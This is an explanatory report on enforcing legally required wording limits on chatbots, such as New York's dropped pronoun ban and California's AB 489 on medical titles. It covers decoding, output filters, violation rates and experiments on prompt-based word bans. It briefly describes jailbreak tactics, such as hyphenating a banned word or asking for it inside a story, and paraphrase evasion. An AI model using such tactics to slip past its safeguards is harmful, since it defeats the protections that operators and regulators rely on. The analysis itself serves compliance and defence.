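# How reliably legally required limits on wording can be enforced on language models

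## What a surface-level rule is and where it can be enforced

Some laws limit what a chatbot may write by forbidding particular words, requiring a notice, or barring a claim, such as the claim to be human. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. Nobody writes the answers in advance, so the company with the legal duty has to control sentences it has not yet seen. How reliably it can do that depends on the kind of rule and on where in the system the company enforces it. A short program can enforce a few rules almost without exception, but no method can guarantee compliance with others.

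*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots, which are, roughly, products that imitate a person and keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. Three of the laws were in force by September 2026, and nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and several forbid chatbots to present themselves as mental health professionals. More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

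The duty falls on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Chatbot laws* that this is true whichever model the chatbot uses. An operator that rents its model from another company is therefore responsible for text generated by a system it only partly controls.

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software turns the scores into probabilities, selects one token and appends it to the text. Then the cycle starts again with the longer text. The usual conversion is

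pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities out when it is high and concentrates them on the top token when it is low.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy customer-support example with four candidate tokens: lookup_order, escalate_case, ask_clarify and deny_request. At temperature 1, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. If the software samples from these probabilities, it picks deny_request in about one run in fifty, even though the model scored it far below the rest.

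The formula gives every token some probability, including a forbidden one, because the exponential of any number is positive. Instructions and training change the scores and can make a word very rare, but they do not set its probability to exactly zero. Software can discard improbable tokens before the draw or always take the most probable one, but whether this excludes the forbidden word still depends on the conversation so far, which users write.

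The most obvious reason the same question gets different answers is that tokens are drawn at random. A little variation remains even when random drawing is turned off. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a score, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these small differences can reverse the order of two tokens with close scores.

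In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, on Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". If a rule had banned "New York City" from that sentence, 8 of the 1,000 answers would have broken it.

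When modified software fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. This makes a server repeatable but not necessarily compliant, since on a given prompt it would break the rule either every time or never. Rounding noise probably matters little for a word that training has already made very rare, because *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise had a negligible impact for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

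### Rules that a program can check

A surface-level rule is one that a program can check using only the characters of the output. Formally, there is a function V that takes the output text y and returns 1 if y complies and 0 if it does not. Compliance with a semantic rule depends on what the output means or implies, so a person or another model has to interpret it.

Researchers have collected many surface-level rules because they are easy to use as tests. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best-known set, the IFEval benchmark, has 25 templates, and that short Python functions can check all of them. The rules listed in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) include required keywords, forbidden words, letter counts and a set number of paragraphs or bullet points.

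The rules legislatures write do not always divide neatly into surface-level and semantic. Five examples are a fixed format, a required sentence, a banned word, a ban on a professional title and a ban on implying something. The fixed format is the most clearly surface-level, and the ban on implying something is the most clearly semantic. The other three can be either, depending on the drafting.

A fixed-format rule such as "Answer in exactly eight words" leaves nothing to interpret once someone has defined "word". Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, count everything between spaces as a word, including headings and formatting marks. The "loose" checker in *SP^2DPO* (2026) passes an answer if the text complies after, for example, its first line or emphasis marks are removed. The two methods can give different results for the same answer, so even a fixed-format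 rule has to state which text the test applies to.

A program can check for a required sentence if the law supplies the exact wording. Washington's law requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure but, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, doesn't specify its exact contents or location. An operator can use a program to check that its chosen notice appeared, but whether that notice satisfies the law is a matter of judgment.

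**A banned word** can also be found by searching the text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) defines the check as requiring that no forbidden keyword appear anywhere in the output, regardless of capitalization. If the search matches any sequence of letters, a ban on "me" also flags "time" and "some". Matching whole words fixes this, but a condition on how the chatbot uses the word is harder to check. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), as introduced in January, would have barred chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" "to describe the advanced chatbot" in conversations with minors. A program can easily find every "I", but it has to interpret the text to tell whether the word refers to the chatbot or to a character in a bedtime story.

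Professional titles are easy to search for, but the search catches too much. A search for "doctor" flags the harmless "ask your doctor" along with "as your doctor", which is the sort of phrase lawmakers had in mind. California Legislature's *CA AB489* prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" that "indicates or implies" that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. Although "term, letter, or phrase" resembles a word list, "indicates or implies" makes this a semantic rule.

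**A ban on implying something.** A later print of the New York bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers outputs "stating or implying" that the AI companion has a personal relationship with the user. No list of strings would catch "the house felt empty while you were at school", which implies such a relationship. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's restrictions in October. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, considered several categories broadly worded or undefined. Gluck asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", which a person must decide before a program can enforce the rule.

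### The places of enforcement

An operator or developer can act on wording at four points between the instruction and the finished answer, and at a fifth outside the model. Acting at each point either makes breaches less frequent (a tendency) or prevents them entirely within a stated scope (a guarantee).

| Place | What it does | Who controls it | Tendency or guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Places standing instructions before the user's conversation | The operator, within the developer's limits | Tendency |
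| Fine-tuning | Changes the model's weights through further training | The developer, and any operator with access to the weights or to a training service | Tendency |
| Constrained decoding | Removes forbidden next tokens during generation | Whoever runs the model | Guarantee for the token sequences it blocks |
| Output filter | Checks generated text and can block or change it before the user sees it | The operator, the developer or both | Guarantee for surface-level rules, tendency for semantic ones |
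| Interface | Displays fixed text around the conversation | The operator | Guarantee for notices, no hold on the model's own words |

A system prompt is ordinary text that the model processes along with the rest of its input. For words the user wants avoided, the system prompt in *SP^2DPO* tells the model, "do not use them at all". Such an instruction shifts the scores of the next tokens, so its effect depends on phrasing. Zhan and colleagues found that compliance with a word count fell from 49.5% to 28.9% when "answer using exactly" was changed to "avoid using any number of words other than".

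Fine-tuning changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that produce the scores, so the altered behavior no longer depends on an instruction. For a surface-level rule, the developer can use the checking program to set the reward during training. Pyatkin and colleagues did this and raised one small model's IFEval score from 82.4 to 92.2, though some failures remained. When asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice, models trained this way tended to follow the restriction but give a worse recipe.

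Constrained decoding is different in kind, because it sets a token's probability to exactly zero. Suppose the software blocks lookup_order in the customer-support example. Its probability drops from 0.637 to zero, and rescaling raises the other three tokens to 0.556, 0.391 and 0.053. Hydari and Iqbal describe the same arithmetic for a common setting that keeps only the most probable tokens. Sampling can never produce the blocked token, whatever the user types. This guarantee has two limits. The same word can be written as several token sequences (with a capital, say, or in two pieces), and the block has to cover them all. The blocked token's probability also moves to whatever else fits the context, which in ordinary prose will often be a synonym.

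An output filter can give the same assurance for a surface-level rule if it runs on the complete text before any of it reaches the user. This makes the user wait and produces some false positives, which are permitted outputs that the filter treats as breaches. A filter for a semantic rule has to be a classifier, often a second language model, and the operator is responsible for its errors.

Some rules can also be enforced in the interface. An operator that must show a notice can have the app display it as a fixed banner and repeat it on a timer, without involving the model. This is surely the simplest way to meet a duty like Washington's, which requires a notice at the start of the interaction and at least every three hours after that. However, the model can still contradict the notice in its replies.

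The party with the legal duty rarely controls all five of these places. An operator that rents a model over the internet writes its own system prompt, runs its own filter and designs its own interface, but it can change training and decoding only as far as the developer allows. An operator that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, controls all five but has to do the work of using them itself.

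A statute can require a guarantee or only a tendency. The Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225* (2026), an early print of the bill, required operators to "prohibit and prevent" claims to be human. A later print requires "reasonable measures" to that end. Read literally, the early wording demands a guarantee on a semantic rule, which none of the places in the table provides.

### Violation rate and three meanings of "reliable"

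Where the most that an operator can get is a tendency, the useful fact is how strong it is. The violation rate is the share of outputs, from a stated set of conversations, that break the rule. With N outputs and the function V from above,

violation rate = 1 − (V(y₁) + V(y₂) + … + V(y_N)) / N.

For a semantic rule a human or a classifier has to supply the ones and zeros, and the rate inherits their mistakes.

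A breach rate means little unless the set of conversations is stated, because the same chatbot may have one rate on recipe requests and a very different one on late-night talks with a lonely teenager. The unit also matters. Under California's AB489, each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a single answer can contain several. Even at one breach in 100,000 answers, a service that sends a million answers a day commits ten breaches daily. The later New York print provides for civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

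People may mean any of three things when they call enforcement reliable, and even a well-measured rate tells us about only one of them. The first is that the rule holds with ordinary users, who are not thinking about it. A sample of normal traffic measures this.

Reliable enforcement may mean that a rule holds even when users try to break it. These users write jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They might ask for a banned word with a hyphen between its letters, or for a story in which a character says what the rule forbids. Because they choose their inputs and can keep trying until something works, a low violation rate in normal traffic is weak evidence that the rule will hold against them.

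Or they may mean that enforcement achieves the purpose of the law. It can fail to do so through paraphrase evasion, where the forbidden content appears in words that the rule does not cover, whether or not anyone intended it. If a pronoun ban is meant to keep children from mistaking software for a friend, a chatbot that writes "this companion missed you today" defeats that purpose with a violation rate of zero. A chatbot that accidentally writes "I" while explaining long division probably misleads nobody, even though it breaks the rule.

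## Two American word bans: New York's pronouns and California's medical titles

New York's ban on "I", "my" and "me" never became law. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in January 2026 as part of bill S9051, an amendment removed it in May, and Governor Hochul signed the rest of the bill in October. California's ban on medical titles, AB 489, became law in October 2025. Both bans target particular words, but whether a word breaks the ban depends on its meaning in context.

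### How the pronoun clause disappeared

The New York State Senate's January print made it unlawful to provide "unsafe chatbot features" to users in New York unless the operator had used an approved method to confirm that the user was an adult. Adults whose age had not been checked would therefore have got the same restricted chatbot as children. The first group of unsafe features were ways to "simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship". The third item in that group was the pronoun clause, which covered "using personal pronouns including but not limited to" the three words, when used "to describe the advanced chatbot".

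The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026) dates the first amended print to May 11 and the second to June 1. The first, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), already omits the pronoun clause. The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--A* (2026), is also an amended print but still has the clause word for word.

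| Subject | January 27 print | May 11 print (A) | June 1 print (B), signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character, or is human, alive or has human emotions | Suggesting that it is a character "that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions" | Same as A |
| Relationships | Suggesting a role such as friend, romantic partner or coach | "Stating or implying" a personal or professional relationship or an authority role | Same as A |
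| Pronouns | Banned when they describe the chatbot | No clause | No clause |
| Opinions | Outputs framed as personal opinions or emotional appeals | The same, "prompted or unprompted" | Same as A |
| Flattery | Banned when the chatbot puts it above the user's safety | Banned | Same as A |
| Deception | No clause | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" | Same as A |
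| Personal information | No use after twelve hours or from an earlier session | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Who can sue | Injured individuals and the attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Who is liable | Developers, operators and whoever controls their compliance | Unchanged | Operators and whoever controls their compliance |
| Start | 180th day after becoming law | Unchanged | January 1, 2027 |

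The Senate passed the bill unanimously on June 4, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, and the Assembly did the same the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Hochul signed it on October 28. Under earlier versions of the bill, a law signed that day would have taken effect in late April 2027. The signed version sets a fixed date that leaves operators about nine weeks, which LaCasse calls a "short turnaround" in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

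The May amendment removed the only clause that named particular words and widened some of the clauses about meaning. Before the amendment, flattery was a breach only if the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. Under the signed law, "What a brilliant question!" may be a breach by itself. The opinion clause now expressly covers opinions the child asks for. If a child types "Which are better, cats or dogs?", the one-word answer "Cats" is arguably the chatbot's opinion, even though it contains no pronoun. A checker needs the question as well as the answer to recognize it as an opinion.

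The law Hochul signed covers general-purpose chatbots even if nobody sells them as companions, although its new name for the regulated product is "covered AI companion". The New York State Senate's signed print defines that term as a system that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which is how the January print defined an "advanced chatbot". The June print added an exemption for research and technical assistance, but only for a chatbot that is unable to respond on other topics, so a homework helper that will also chat about a breakup isn't exempt.

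In all three prints, the law bans "design features" that generate the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction. How strictly operators have to comply depends on how that wording is read. "At any point" suggests that a single sentence is enough to break the law. Operators would then need a guarantee, which no method provides for rules about meaning. But "design features" suggests something the operator built in or left in, so an operator could argue that one odd sentence in a million conversations isn't a feature of the design. On that reading, a low violation rate might be enough.

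### Which "I" is the chatbot?

Suppose a chatbot's whole output is "I am so proud of you." The January clause permits this sentence if a boy has asked for a line to write in his sister's graduation card, because "I" then refers to the boy. The clause forbids it if he has just told the chatbot his exam result, because "I" then refers to the chatbot. The checking function V(y) takes only the output text y, which is identical in both cases, so it must return the same value for both and be wrong in one. The pronoun ban was therefore a semantic rule, even though it named three specific words.

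The clause covers only "using" the pronouns "to describe the advanced chatbot". Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Albany is the capital of New York" uses the word "Albany" to talk about a city, while "'Albany' has six letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. A chatbot that explains to a pupil that "me" is the object form of "I" has mentioned two of the banned pronouns without using either to describe itself.

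The table shows how the January clause and the signed law apply to some awkward outputs, and compares the results with a case-insensitive search for the three words. The verdicts are interpretations of the text, since no court has ruled on these questions.

| Output | Word search | January pronoun clause | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your coach's email says, "I moved practice to Friday." | Flags | Permits: "I" is the coach | Permits |
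| "I can smell the sea," said the fox. | Flags | Permits: "I" is a character | Permits |
| I am writing to apply for the summer job. (a draft for the user) | Flags | Permits: "I" is the user | Permits |
| World War I began in 1914. | Flags | Permits: "I" is a numeral | Permits |
| "Me" is the object form of "I". | Flags | Permits: mention only | Permits |
| I am an AI, not a person. | Flags | Forbids | Permits |
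| This assistant thinks you should forgive her. | Misses | Permits: no pronoun for the chatbot | Probably forbids, as an opinion |
| Encontré tres opciones. (Spanish: "I found three options.") | Misses | Probably permits: no pronoun | Permits |

The first five rows are false positives, and a checker that understood the text would get all five right.

Flagging "I am an AI, not a person" is a different kind of mistake. The search is correct, because the clause does forbid the sentence, but the sentence expresses exactly what the bill's sponsors wanted children to understand. The clause is over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids things that do not cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and a better checker would only enforce it more thoroughly.

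The last two rows show the opposite fault, under-inclusion, where a rule leaves out things that do cause the harm. The pronoun clause doesn't cover "This assistant thinks you should forgive her", although the sentence gives personal advice and implies that the speaker has thoughts. In Spanish the verb ending marks the first person, so speakers usually leave the pronoun out. The words "including but not limited to" would have extended the ban to the Spanish pronoun "yo", but a verb ending is not a pronoun, so a chatbot could have talked about itself in Spanish and rarely broken the rule.

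Those same words also leave it unclear which English words are covered. "We" in "we can try the next problem" presumably includes the chatbot. "It" is a personal pronoun too, so on a literal reading "This assistant is software, and it makes mistakes" was a breach. Probably nobody intended that, but an operator compiling a list of words to block would have had to decide whether to include "it".

Role-play is harder to judge than any case in the table. If a child asks the chatbot to be the fox and it answers "I can smell the sea", careful readers could disagree about whether "I" describes the chatbot or the part it is playing. In the January print, this question didn't matter because another clause banned suggesting that the chatbot was any real or fictional character. The signed law bans this only for characters that are human or alive or have human emotions. A fox is alive, so the role-play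 may be a breach even though the story about the fox is not.

A drafter could have turned the clause into a surface-level rule by making its list exhaustive and deleting "to describe the advanced chatbot". A short program could then enforce it almost without exception, but chatbots could no longer draft a child's letter, quote an email or write "World War I". Exempting text inside quotation marks would allow the email and the fox, but not the letter, which normally has no quotation marks around it. The exemption would also allow any "I" inside quotation marks that referred to the chatbot itself.

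### The arguments over the clause

The Business Council, a New York business association, opposed the whole bill in a May 9 memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). It argued that the pronoun ban would "fundamentally break natural language interaction for all chatbots". It gave the example of a shopping assistant that says "I found three options for you", which the bill would have classed as an unsafe feature.

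The example is weak because the January print exempted chatbots offered solely for customer service or for information about a company's products, so a store's own assistant would probably have been exempt. The objection does apply to a general-purpose chatbot used for shopping, but "fundamentally break" seems too strong even then, because "Here are three options" gives the user the same information. The Council's claim that first-person language "is not inherently harmful" is stronger, since a chatbot that says "I" while listing products is unlikely to make anyone think it is a friend.

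The Council also objected that the ban on personal opinions would stop an AI tutor from saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". That objection still applies after the amendment, which dropped the pronoun clause but kept the opinion clause. Deleting "I think" might satisfy the opinion clause, which applies to outputs "framed as" the chatbot's opinions, but "You did a great job on that answer" could still count as flattery. Operators therefore have a reason to discourage "I think" and "I feel" even under the signed law, although avoiding these phrases will not be enough to comply.

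The clause disappeared from the Senate bill two days after the date on the memo. The timing suggests that the memo was the cause but does not prove it. The May print also ended lawsuits by injured individuals, as the Council had asked, and the June print met another of its complaints by removing developers from the list of liable parties. But the bill kept two provisions the Council had attacked, the twelve-hour limit on personal information and the attorney general's power to add further features by regulation, and the wider flattery clause went entirely against the Council's interests.

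The bill's supporters mainly cited emotional attachment and self-harm. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* explains that the bill targets the ways chatbots can create emotional connections with minors, including outputs suggesting that a chatbot "has personal opinions, pronouns, and experiences human emotions". This treats pronouns as one more sign of a person. In a later statement published by the New York State Senate, Gonzalez tied the bill to the death of Adam Raine, who, in the senator's words, "died by suicide with the help of ChatGPT". At the signing, Hochul criticized chatbots that encourage self-harm or end up "pretending to be their friend or more", as Yanes (2026) reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. These concerns give much less support to a ban on "I" than to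 regulating what a chatbot claims and encourages.

The public case for the bill did not establish whether first-person wording by itself leads children to treat a chatbot as a person. Gonzalez's announcement credits "the most current research on AI companions" but names no study of pronouns. The advocacy group Common Sense Media helped develop the bill. Its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), reports that nearly three quarters of teens had used AI companions in 2025 and that one in three found the interactions as satisfying as those with real-life friends. It attributes the attachment to "emotional mirroring, persistent validation, and constant availability".

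A chatbot can do all of that without saying "I". "That sounds so lonely. You deserve better friends than them" mirrors and validates, and it contains none of the three banned words. Usage figures also can't isolate the effect of one word. Researchers would have to give young users the same answers with and without "I" and compare how much each group came to see the chatbot as a person. The announcement and the fact sheet cite no such experiment, so the pronoun clause rested on a plausible guess, while its drawbacks for ordinary writing were easy to see.

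### California's medical titles

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), approved on October 11, 2025, contains two prohibitions. The first builds on older laws, such as the Medical Practice Act and the Dental Practice Act, that already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain professional words and letters. AB 489 makes such bans enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the terms "in the advertising or functionality" of the product. The bill therefore covers developers, whom New York's final print left out.

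AB 489 doesn't list the titles, so an operator has to collect them, including letters such as "M.D.", from the statutes for each profession. Even a complete list of those titles wouldn't include every restricted term, because the older laws also cover "any other terms that imply" authority to practice, according to the Legislature's summary.

The second prohibition, on wording that "indicates or implies" a licensed professional, is broader because it doesn't require a listed title, but the implied professional must be "a natural person". A chatbot called "Robo-Doc, M.D." that labels itself as software on every screen probably doesn't imply that a natural person is answering, so the second prohibition may not apply. The first might still apply if the letters "M.D." suggest that somebody holds a license.

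A search for titles, like a search for pronouns, doesn't distinguish between use and mention. It flags "M.D. stands for doctor of medicine", which only mentions the title, as well as "Dr. Patel's letter asks you to fast before the test", which uses one for a real doctor. Abbreviations can also match unrelated words. "DO" is the degree of an osteopathic physician and also one of the most common verbs in English, and "RN" can mean registered nurse or, in a teenager's message, "right now". Matching capitals and periods removes some of these false positives but misses a chatbot that signs itself "your rn".

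The list also misses some claims to be a clinician. "In twenty years of treating patients, I've seen this rash many times" contains no title, but it implies that the speaker is an experienced clinician. California's law covers it only through the words "indicates or implies", which make the rule depend on what a sentence means.

"M.D." is still a much better target for a word filter than "I". It is rare in most conversations, so an operator can block it or send each occurrence for review and lose little. The title is also misleading in itself, because a reader who sees "M.D." after a name assumes that someone holds a medical degree. "I" implies nothing of the kind, and it appears in a large share of harmless sentences. A word list is most useful when the word itself is deceptive and has few other uses.

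An operator can comply with part of AB 489 without controlling what the model generates. "Advertising" covers text that people write in advance, and "functionality" presumably includes fixed text such as the chatbot's name and the caption under its picture. An operator can search all of this before release and correct it once. Only the sentences the model generates afterwards need the less certain methods.

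AB 489 treats each use as a separate violation, which is easy to apply to a title because a program can count the occurrences. Implications are harder to count. The sentence about the rash might contain one prohibited phrase or two, depending on whether "twenty years of treating patients" and "I've seen this rash many times" each imply a license, and the statute gives no way to divide them. New York's law is even less clear about what to count. It sets penalties "per violation" but prohibits providing unsafe features to a user, so violations could be counted by sentence, by feature or by child.

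## Telling a model not to use a word

The easiest way to enforce a ban on a word is to write the ban into the system prompt. Any operator can do this in a minute without access to the model's weights, and OpenAI has used the method to try to stop a model from talking about goblins. In one 2026 experiment, the banned word still appeared in 44% of the answers to the hardest questions. In another from that year, which used larger models and an easier task, it appeared in about 2%.

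### The pull of the obvious answer

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested 2,500 questions with one obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. They were divided equally among idioms with the last word missing, facts, common-sense questions, short descriptions and surreal sentences. To make sure that the answer was obvious, Rana kept a question only if a second model, which had not seen the intended word, gave the same answer.

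Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Rana gave it each question in two versions. The plain version asked for exactly one English word, and the other added "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer", with the word banned for that question in place of Paris. Rana sampled 16 answers to each question with the ban, 40,000 in all, and used a program to search them for the banned word.

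Rana's measure of how hard a word is to suppress is its **semantic pressure**, P₀. This is the probability that the answer's first word is the target word when nobody has banned it. The word may come with or without a capital, or with a space in front, so the calculation adds up the variants:

P₀ = Σᵥ P(v) · P(end | v)

Here P(v) is the probability of the tokens that spell variant v, and P(end | v) is the probability that the word ends after those tokens. The second term prevents "Parisian" from being counted as "Paris".

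| Semantic pressure before the ban | Questions | Answers containing the banned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to all 40,000 answers:

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.674, and σ turns this into a violation probability of 6.5%. At P₀ = 0.5 the expression is −1.57 and the probability is 17%. At P₀ = 0.9 they are −0.466 and 39%. The curve fits the five averages in the table closely, but two questions with the same pressure can have very different violation rates, so it predicts the average rate for a class of questions better than the rate for any one of them.

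The curve also starts surprisingly high, with a violation rate of 5% even at P₀ = 0, for a word that the model would otherwise never have used. A likely reason is that the ban mentions the word. Rana also recorded the model's answer when software always picks the most likely token. Among the 1,004 questions with the lowest pressure, this answer broke the ban in 62 cases, and in those cases the ban had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In the other 942, the ban had lowered the probability by only 0.02, since it was already close to zero. By these figures, the ban raised the word's average probability across the whole group by roughly 0.7 percentage points. An operator who forbids a word that its chatbot almost never uses may therefore make the chatbot more likely to use it.

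New York's limit would have applied to "I", a word a chatbot is likely to use whenever a child asks what it found or what it thinks. Rana's results suggest that an instruction not to say "I" would often fail in those conversations. They also suggest that an instruction might be unnecessary, or even harmful, for California's "M.D.", which a chatbot is unlikely to use in nearly every conversation.

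These rates probably don't carry over directly to a commercial chatbot. A one-word answer leaves no room to write around the ban. In a normal sentence, a model that may not say "Paris" could write "the city on the Seine", but here it has to give a wrong or odd word to comply. On the other hand, a common word like "I" has dozens of chances to appear in a long answer. Rana also tested only one model.

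### What happened inside the network

Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 successive layers. Each layer adds to an internal state, from which the model computes its token scores after the last layer. Rana calculated how probable the banned word would have been if the computation had stopped after each layer. The probability was close to zero everywhere up to layer 21 and rose only in the last six layers, 22 to 27.

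The failures and successes diverged in those layers. On high-pressure questions, where P₀ was at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the ban was nearly the same in the cases that would later fail (0.94) and those that would succeed (0.93). With the ban, it was 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes.

Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. In the last layer, the feed-forward part added 12.4 to the banned word's score when the model failed to avoid the word and 9.7 when it succeeded. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Together, the two parts added about 3.2 more to the score in failures than in successes. Because the software exponentiates scores to get probabilities, that difference makes a word about 24 times as likely relative to its rivals,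 if nothing else changes.

To test whether the late layers carry the effect of the ban, Rana took 250 questions and replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the state from the run without the ban. When the model had successfully avoided the banned word, doing this at the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38, undoing much of the suppression. When the model had failed to avoid it, the swap lowered the probability by up to 0.15, because the ban had left more of the word in the state than the plain question did. The same swap in the first 18 layers had almost no effect.

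The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't explain why it fails in some cases and succeeds in others. The first version of the paper had not made this comparison.

Priming, where naming the word makes it more likely, does not explain most failures either. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures it clearly lowered the probability, but not enough to keep the word out, and in the remaining third it changed little. Rana suggests forbidding a category instead ("Do not mention any cities"), which avoids naming the word, but did not test this. An operator who did so would also ban much more than the law requires.

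### Several rules at once

A chatbot's system prompt usually contains more than one rule. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules each. The rules were of 36 surface-level types, and a program made all 369,753 checks.

If a model keeps each rule with some probability, and breaking one rule has no bearing on breaking another, the chance of keeping all k rules is the product

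p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Testing rules one at a time can hide how often a model breaks at least one of them. If a model keeps each of ten rules in 95% of answers, and the failures are independent, about 40% of answers will break at least one rule (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Vasileva tested the assumption that failures on different rules are independent. She measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of rules, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The average was 0.067. The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that requires the right number.

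The chance of keeping any one rule also falls as rules are added. Averaged over all models, it was about 72% × 0.922^(k−1) for k rules, which gives 41% when there are eight. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power predicts that fewer than one answer in a thousand will satisfy all eight rules, but the real figure was 5.7%. The estimate is too low partly because it averages strong and weak models before multiplying, and partly because failures cluster a little. Multiplying the probabilities explains why success falls so sharply, but it doesn't give an operator an exact rate from an average.

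The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, kept all its rules more than half the time with up to six of them, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus managed five. For 12 of the 15 models, success fell below half at three rules or fewer. Some rules held up much better than others, however:

| Rule | Kept when it was the only rule | Kept across all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Do not use digits | 99% | 83% |
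| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Do not use a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| Start sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Never use the same word twice | 47% | 28% |

Banning a word was the most robust of all 36 types of rule. Even when given eight or more rules at once, models obeyed it 87% of the time. The rule requires no counting or planning, and an essay on renewable energy can usually avoid any particular word, unlike a one-word answer. This test is much closer to an operator's situation than Rana's, so its result is more encouraging.

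A banned letter was far harder to avoid, probably because a single letter occurs in thousands of tokens. In 989 of the 5,267 failures, the model declined the task and used the forbidden letter in explaining why. GPT-5.4 Pro failed only 431 times, and 397 of those failures were refusals of this kind. A refusal can break a legal ban on words in the same way. A chatbot that refuses to pose as a doctor by writing "I am not an M.D." has used both the title and the pronoun.

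Vasileva also tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing did not help. Letting it check and revise its answer raised the number of rules it could handle by only one or two, as did generating five answers and counting a success if any complied. The five attempts gave only about two fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have given, because a model that fails on a prompt tends to fail again in the same way. Operators therefore can't rely on regenerating bad answers to fix the prompts that cause trouble.

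The upper end of this test is deliberately extreme. No legislature is likely to require sentences in alphabetical order whose word counts form a palindrome, and Vasileva estimates that real systems typically combine two to six high-level rules. Models are also improving quickly. With a single rule, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 68% of tests, GPT-5.4 Pro in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 98%. Later models will probably do better still, but their success rates for each rule will still multiply, so a model that follows each of ten rules 99.9% of the time would break at least one in about 1% of answers.

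### When the user asks for the word

In both experiments, everyone involved wanted the model to obey, but users often want something else. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, and McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured how well this works in *IH-Benchmark*. In 499 test cases, the system prompt set a rule and the user's message asked for something that would break it. They ran each case five times on each of 32 model configurations.

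Models followed the rules on wording and format, which included banned words, in 84.5% of these conflicts on average. GPT 5.4 at its medium reasoning setting scored 97.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.6%, and the weakest model, GLM 4.7 Flash, scored 39.2%. The choice of model therefore matters a lot to an operator who depends on such an instruction.

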